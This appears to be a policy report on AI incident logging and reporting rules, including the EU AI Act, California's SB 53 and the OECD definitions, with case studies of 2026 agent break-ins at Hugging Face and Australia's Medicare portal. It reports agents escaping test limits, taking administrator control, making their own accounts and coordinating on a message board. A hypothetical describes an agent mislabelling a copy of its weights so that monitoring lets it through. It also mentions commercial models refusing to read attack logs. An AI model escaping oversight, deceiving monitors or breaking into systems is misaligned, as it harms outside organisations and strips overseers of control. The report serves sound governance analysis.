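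States have tried to go further in talks under the Convention. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The chair's draft, which the group revised through 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. The last sessions under the mandate were scheduled for March 2026 and for late August to early September 2026.

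These sessions could produce at most a recommendation. The Convention's review conference is due to consider the group's work in November 2026, and a new protocol would bind only the states that consented to it. Because the group works by consensus, a single determined state can remove or weaken a requirement. States would have an obvious reason to oppose a detailed logging duty, since their own logs could later be used as evidence against them.

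### When the log becomes surveillance

A record of who approved what also shows how people work. The entries that would help investigate the pump order could also show the hospital how many orders each clerk handles in an hour, how long each one hesitates and when they take breaks. The logs also include customers and patients, often without their knowledge.

In December 2023, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over its monitoring of warehouse workers. Workers tracked parcels with handheld scanners, and the company turned the scan times into measures of each worker. One measure flagged anyone who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the last, and another flagged a scanner left idle for ten minutes or more. CNIL considered the monitoring excessive and also objected to keeping all the data for 31 days. Amazon disputed the findings. A hospital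 that followed the proposal to look for approvals too fast to be genuine would be using a similar speed measure, and could end up in the same dispute even if its intentions were good.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits what an organisation may do with such records. The organisation must have a legal basis for collecting personal data, collect no more than it needs, use the data only for compatible purposes and delete them when those purposes end. A bank that reports its traders' identities can cite a legal obligation as its basis. Most deployers of AI can't do that for approvers' names, because Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require them. They would usually have to show that their legitimate interest outweighs the intrusion. A clear legal duty to name approvers could protect privacy better than leaving the matter to employers, if the same law also specified what to record,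 how it could be used and when it must be deleted.

The AI Act does only part of this. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Logs must be kept for at least six months, with no maximum, although data-protection law can require earlier deletion. The international logging draft leaves each organisation to decide who may read, write or delete entries.

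A record can include names while restricting who may see them. In the *Pankki S* case of 2023, a Finnish bank's customer, who had also worked there, wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those searches, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights.

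The hospital could apply the same idea by storing a code in place of each clerk's name and giving the key to someone outside the clerks' line of management. Anyone looking up a name would have to give a reason, and the lookup would also be recorded. The hospital could delete routine records on a fixed date, but keep those for any order under investigation until the investigation ended. In a department of three, a determined employer could still identify a clerk from the shift rota. These measures would also do little to stop the hospital from collecting more information than it needs.

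The surveillance objection is therefore strongest against logs that capture everything a person does at a screen, and weaker against a short record of approvals for consequential actions. But investigators often want the fuller log, because the planted text in a catalogue page or the wording of a confirmation screen may explain the failure. Much of that material concerns the agent rather than the clerk, so an organisation can keep the agent's inputs in detail and record only the clerk's decision, its stated meaning and what the screen showed.

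## Which AI failures must be reported: definitions, thresholds and deadlines

The Dublin hospital would probably never have to tell an AI regulator about its agents' €2,800 overspend, even if it kept perfect records of it. Most duties to report AI failures fall on a small number of companies and apply only after severe harm. The laws differ on how severe the harm must be, how quickly the company must report it, and whether a failure inside the company's own laboratory counts.

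| Rule | Reportable event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? | Do training, testing and internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Probably not, as the duty concerns systems in use |
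| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Provider, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Act: as for Article 73. Code: a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Internal use appears to count; testing is disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, except for one kind of deception | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
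| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from early 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California |
| OECD definitions | AI incident, serious AI incident, AI hazard | Nobody has a duty | None | For incidents, yes; for hazards, no | Yes, development counts as well as use |

### The two European duties

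Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

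The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. For example, a six-hour power cut is serious but reversible. *AI Act Incident Notification* adds that whether an incident counts as serious depends on the provider that reports it, so two providers could treat the same failure differently.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadlines in the table, and the duty is lighter where an industry already has its own reporting rules. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so probably no company has to report under Article 73 yet.

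The Commission also does not appear to have published final guidance on the article. It consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are reportable only if the provider connects them to one of the four results.

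The draft guidance does not cover Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The time runs from when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

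The five-day category widens the duty considerably. It includes the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from secure storage, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt. However, Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Commission guidance that includes them isn't binding. They think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future ones might not be.

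The code doesn't require providers to report near misses separately. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider's serious-incident report includes data on near misses that are likely to be connected to the incident, and the Commission's reporting template has a place for this data. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after a related serious incident has happened.

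### The American states, China and the OECD

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or have started to. It lists four critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
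3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition would apparently not cover a cyberattack that an agent carried out on its own initiative if it caused $900 million in damage but no injuries.

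Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Fischer and Presta say New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. A shorter deadline doesn't help if an event never meets the definition, and they think no agent break-out up to the end of November 2026 clearly met it.

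They also found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. If Congress or a federal agency creates such a duty, California's emergency office may accept compliance with it in place of the state's rule, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without direction from an operator or an adversary, and that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight.

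In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required reporting for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content in its service's output to stop it and report it to the authorities. This duty could cover harmless text but exclude a dangerous loss of control, because it depends on whether the content is illegal.

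The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is close to the AI Act's, but adds serious harm to communities. The European Commission (2025) says the draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the OECD's work wherever possible. The OECD refers to "one or more AI systems", a difference that may matter for agents.

### One near miss under four definitions

Suppose an AI company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, sells it in California and the EU, and has signed the code of practice. An engineer asks an internal agent running on the model to free up storage space. The agent copies the model's weights to an account outside the company's protected network and labels the transfer as a routine backup, so the monitoring software lets it through. Forty minutes later, the engineer finds the copy and deletes it. According to the access log, nobody had opened it.

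| Definition | Must the company report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agent isn't a high-risk system, and no listed harm followed |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Probably, within five days | The weights left secure storage without authorisation |
| SB 53 | Possibly, within 15 days | The false label may be deception, but the company must also decide whether it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
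| OECD | No | The event is a hazard, and the OECD definitions create no duty |

Small changes to the story would reverse some of the answers. If the monitoring software had stopped the transfer, the event would be a near miss under the code, and the company wouldn't have to report it separately. If the agent had labelled the transfer honestly, California's deception category would no longer apply, even though the weights had left the network. To work out its duties, the company would need a record of where the weights went, what the agent wrote about the transfer, and whether the engineer had permitted it.

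### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** AI was a cause of the incident.
2. **Scope:** no existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, applies.
3. **Immediate escalation:** a model assisted with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights were stolen, or its developer lost control.
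4. **Pattern:** the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period, in which case the assessor treats them as a group.
5. **Harm:** the harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic).
6. **Spread across borders:** containment needs other countries' help.
7. **Irreversibility:** permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** a narrowly avoided incident has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

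The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
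| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
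| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework by asking whether and where it would have escalated each incident in their sample, and then varying the facts. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. The sample included only incidents that somebody had already documented, so the exercise can't show how many false alarms the framework would produce in daily use.

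Two of the five escalations are open to question. The incidents involving sexualised images and psychological harm escalated at the severity step after the assessors grouped many small events. But neither incident met the scale's description of level 4 in any single category of harm, and the framework has no method for combining several level 3 scores. The assessors may well be right that these harms were severe, but they don't seem to have based that judgement on the scale.

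The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is grounds for immediate escalation, but the incident never reached that criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It would be safer to keep such a case as a provisional alert while investigators obtain the chat records. In the coding agent case, Gomez and colleagues couldn't identify the operator or the underlying model. A good authorisation record would have included both.

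### Why serious harms escape the rules, and what might catch them

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that let incidents go undetected. The most basic is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model give someone useful advice on making a weapon but never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the eventual damage. International health rules already have automatic triggers of this kind for diseases such as smallpox.

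Their criticism of California is too mild on one point. They quote the definition in SB 53's whistleblower section, which counts the theft of model weights if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The definition that determines what companies must report omits property damage, so a theft that caused only financial losses would be reportable only if it met the $1 billion threshold in the catastrophic-risk category.

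Another pattern is assessing each incident on its own. Grok's users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while Gomez and colleagues rate millions together at 4 or 5. They recommend grouping incidents with the same root cause, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to do for computer failures. One of DORA's thresholds is a financial impact above €100,000. If a single fault caused a €2,800 overspend at each of 36 hospitals, the total of €100,800 would just cross that threshold. Grouping therefore depends on someone collecting small reports and recognising the common fault, even if most of the reports never reach a regulator.

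Some thresholds are hard to check with the data a developer has. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but a model developer can't normally see its users' medical records. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are precise but exclude a lot of harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm without reaching either figure. They prefer DORA's intermediate measures, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage longer than 24 hours or effects in at least two EU countries. A bank can count its clients fairly easily, but a developer whose model runs inside other companies' products might need those companies' logs to do the same.

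The remaining pattern concerns harms that have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Treating this as a permanent incident would produce constant alerts that people would learn to ignore, but never counting it would leave regulators unaware of it. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and reporting abnormal changes, much as banks track fraud losses against a baseline. If the baseline were 0.07% and the upper limit 0.09%, a rise to 0.08% would not need a report but a rise to 0.10% would.

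Reporting changes in the rate of harm requires companies to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and then set tolerances. Using a baseline could also make the existing level of harm look acceptable. If a steady 500,000 people a week were affected, companies would never have to report a change, so a regulator would need to decide separately whether that level was tolerable.

Even well-designed reporting triggers depend on the companies that hold the data. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers usually see early warning signs first but have the least institutional incentive to report them.

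### Failures with several systems and no single cause

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is too narrowly designed around one system, one occurrence and a simple causal link to harm. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading systems reacting to one another helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off market value within minutes.

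The Dublin orders are a small example of the same problem. Each sub-agent kept to its limit, but together the two overspent. If a form had room for only one malfunctioning system, the hospital would have to blame an agent that had done what its token allowed.

The Act may be more flexible than the draft guidance, because Article 3(49) covers harm that a system "indirectly" leads to. In practice, it is hard to decide which provider must report when each can truthfully say that its own system worked. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise cumulative harm and interactions between systems, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. Outsiders might notice that prices had risen across a market when no single provider could, but they would struggle to prove the cause without a shared identifier connecting the companies' logs.

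### How low the threshold should be

Lower thresholds would catch more early warnings but could also produce far more reports than anyone could read. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000. That could still mean almost 1,500 conversations in one sample from one company. If each needed its own report, regulators might spend their time on paperwork and miss a warning about stolen model weights.

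Another objection is the cost of compliance. Eurasia Review points out that independent evaluations, protected logs and careful reporting require expertise, so a standard that only the largest laboratories could meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and share dangerous failures. Vague definitions add to the cost, because a cautious company will pay lawyers to examine every odd output and may report many of them anyway. The number of companies affected could also grow. The EU code's drafters assumed only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

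These are good reasons not to send every malfunction to a regulator within 72 hours, but they don't justify ignoring everything below the level of a disaster. Tiered reporting would match the speed and detail of a report to the danger:

| Event | Possible form of report |
|---|---|
| Weights leave secure storage, or a developer loses control of a model | Immediate notification, even if nobody is hurt |
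| A safeguard stops an agent from doing something dangerous | Short entry in a periodic summary |
| Several small failures share a cause | One combined report |
| A continuing harm affects many users | Regular figures, with a prompt report if the rate rises abnormally |
| An ordinary error has no wider significance | Entry in the company's own log |

Parts of this scheme already exist. The EU code lets a provider combine similar serious incidents in one report. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to reduce the burden on smaller teams.

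Tiers reduce the volume of reports more than they reduce a company's compliance costs, because the company must still detect and classify an event before it can assign it to a tier with lighter reporting requirements. The company could also put a serious event in the lowest tier. A regulator could check for this by comparing a sample of minor entries with the underlying logs, provided the company was required to keep the logs.

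## How the agent break-ins of 2026 were recorded and reported

During 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training broke into outside organisations' computers. People worked out what the agents had done and told the affected organisations much faster in some cases than in others.

OpenAI has published a detailed chronology of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs an Australian case from government emails and text messages. The dates for the other incidents are less complete. Sibenco dates the disclosures by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Anadolu Agency traced Anthropic's break-ins to April. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's case became public.

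| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI notified EU authorities, date not given | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, through the agency that runs the portal | About 23 September, by the prime minister |
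| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | – | – | – | – | Nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | – | – | – | – | 4 August |

A dash means that none of these accounts gives the date. It was 18 June in the United States when the Medicare break-in happened, so some accounts use that date.

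### Two logs of the same break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, the agents had rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

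The analysis nearly stalled when the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the log because it contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Organisations that plan to rely on AI to read their logs should probably check beforehand that the model will process logs containing attack commands.

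Even with a good log, the victim couldn't identify the attacker. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered it or whose it was. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to strange activity in its own research network, but at first the company saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, the two companies compared their evidence by hand and made the connection. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

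OpenAI also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess how the agents had behaved. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These messages and files gave investigators a partial record of the agents' collaboration, though no one had designed them for that purpose.

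METR's investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI describes it as covering the models' behaviour, which is narrower than the whole incident. GovAI thinks the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered. One is what the agents were after, on which OpenAI and METR came to different views even though both had unusually good access to the records. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test online, while METR thought they seemed more interested in how the test's scoring worked than in stealing answers.

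The damage is also hard to establish. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but Dubach notes that this doesn't show that the agents were unable to make one or that they accessed nothing else. Both companies revised their public accounts as they learned more. Dubach sensibly regards dated corrections as a good sign, because readers can see what each company knew at the time, and criticises only silent edits.

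### Warnings that reached the wrong people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a less flattering part of OpenAI's report. The company had several chances to notice the problem:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
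- On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the agents' access and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or how much it mattered, although a team had seen it six weeks earlier.

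The events of 27 June and 5 July look like near misses for outsiders, but it's not clear that reporting them would have protected Hugging Face. The agents later escaped through a different flaw, and at the time of the earlier events nobody knew where they would go. However, agents on an unrelated task had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

OpenAI was quick to report the flaw the agents had exploited, telling the maker of the internal service on 6 July, a day after the second alert. Software companies have long had a custom of reporting flaws to whoever can fix them, but they had no equivalent custom for reporting that their own AI agents had searched for flaws and used them.

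### Who had authorised the agents

None of the accounts cited here names a person who authorised an agent to enter an outside system. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and I see no reason to doubt that. Somebody presumably started each test, and OpenAI may well have recorded who. But that person permitted agents to solve security problems in an isolated environment, so knowing who it was would explain very little about the break-in.

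A record of each run's limits would have been more useful. OpenAI's restrictions varied with the task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or software downloads, so a responder who saw an agent online couldn't tell from that alone whether it had broken a rule. If every run had carried its limits in machine-readable form, software could have checked the agent's activity against them in May.

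OpenAI's setup also made it harder to tell agents apart, because many runs shared a credential for the internal service. A log entry showing that credential wouldn't by itself identify the agent. The agents later created their own administrator accounts, so an account name wasn't reliable evidence that a person was involved. Responders removed 22 of these accounts on 20 July.

The most consequential human decision in the published chronology may be the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. Investigators need to know who gave that advice, what they had seen and whether they had the authority to stop the run. The public probably doesn't need the name, because it would be easy to blame whoever was on call that night for a failure by many people.

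The lack of an authorising person also matters in criminal law. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. They argue that when an agent acts by itself, no clear responsible party can be identified.

### Searching old logs

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

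So OpenAI had plenty of logs, but no person or software had been reading them for this purpose. How long the logs were kept also mattered. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025, about eleven months. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will set for high-risk systems, would already have deleted the logs for almost half of that period.

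Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian parliament that the company had done its own search, reviewing "hundreds of millions of transcripts", and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have caught such break-ins. Anthropic could measure this by planting known break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

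### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in parts of the Australian state of Victoria, figures that were supposed to be public. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got past the site's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

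OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the incident and 84 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts.

OpenAI sent the message to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports a minister's admission that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reproduces parts of the email, which announced "a security vulnerability" found while reviewing its model's activity. The email explained that the model had used the flaw to read internal files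 and had created a test file on the server, but a reader skimming the inbox could easily have taken it for an ordinary tip about a weak website.

Much the same route had worked well in July, when OpenAI told a software company about a flaw in its product, but it was a poor way to tell a foreign government that an American company's agent had been inside one of the government's systems. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

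Services Australia's security team did not see the email until about 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and that evening it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. By then, at least 88 days had passed since the agent found the flaw, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. For at least 34 of those days, OpenAI knew about the flaw and could have warned Services Australia.

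The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the break-in on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute seems to have been almost an afterthought. A ministerial adviser suggested contacting it, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". A briefing the day before had classed the incident as low impact with no regulatory implications. That may have described the data fairly, but it left out what was unusual about the event.

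OpenAI might also have told the public before the government was ready. On 16 September, the company had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports on other cases. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting outsiders go on a slower track, which might be why the Medicare case wasn't included. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal was already offline, so protecting it was a weaker reason for secrecy than it would have been a week earlier, although other government systems might have had the same flaw.

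Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He said both OpenAI's delay in telling the government and the way it did so were unacceptable. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, so the company had at least one earlier chance to tell the government.

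OpenAI published an apology, and on 6 October Kwon repeated it before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

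By then OpenAI had begun monitoring training runs in real time, and Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the company itself reported it while under political pressure, but it suggests that most of the 84-day delay came from how OpenAI worked and that delays this long can be avoided.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for the AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, and for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. HeadTopics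 adds that reporting would be mandatory, with a deadline, and that companies that report promptly could expect some protection from penalties.

The Australian government expects to announce details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to put legislation before parliament in 2027. It has not set the reporting period. It has also not released the full review, which Albanese attributed to national security. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

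When the reporting period starts will matter as much as how long it lasts. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government by 15 August. If the 72 hours had started only when OpenAI finished validating the facts, its September email might have met the limit.

### What the reporting laws required

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials said the incident didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had anticipated this difficulty in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They examined each condition for deception of the developer, the only category that could apply without the harm that the others require.

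The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was uncertain whether they had deceived anyone or simply used every means available. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that the report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but a company often can't judge these points until somebody has investigated.

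A compulsory report might not have added much. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. In July they listed questions that such a summary would leave unanswered, including how OpenAI had detected the break-in and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's voluntary report in August answered both. With voluntary reporting, however, a company can choose what to disclose, and one that discloses a lot may attract more criticism than a competitor that stays quiet.

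In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an "investigation". That word could refer to several things, because the AI Act allows the Commission to request documents and information from a provider, and separately to evaluate a model or impose fines. A request for information is a much smaller step than the others. Formal proceedings may not be under way, so it is safer to conclude only that the Office wanted more than OpenAI had first supplied.

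### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI may have had no duty to notify the EU even if the break-in was serious enough. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover tests of that prototype, and OpenAI's notification was voluntary for that model.

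There are also arguments for applying the duty to report incidents while a model is still in development. Providers of the most capable models have to notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects providers to manage serious risks from then on. It would be odd to require a company to manage those risks during development but not to report an incident they caused. However, guidelines can't override an exclusion in the Act itself.

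Article 2(8) also says that testing in real-world conditions is not excluded. The Act defines such testing as something done outside a laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. It seems a stretch to apply this to a laboratory test, even one in which the agent got into another company's servers.

The AI Office has a better argument for the other model involved in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a product name and was more than a research prototype. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the exclusion for earlier testing wouldn't cover it. The Office could then ask about the whole incident without first settling the status of the prototype. There would still be a gap if the next break-in involved only an unreleased model.

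Arnold and Llerena argue that this gap is likely to matter more over time. Developers are the first to use their most capable models, and they sometimes run them with fewer safeguards to measure what they can do. So an exclusion that makes sense for a small experiment also covers some of the riskiest use.

### Break-ins that nobody has made public

GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached organisations and government evaluators. The public therefore knows only about cases in which a victim noticed, a developer searched its logs and chose to disclose what it found, or an outsider asked. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, but only a few of those incidents are publicly known in any detail.

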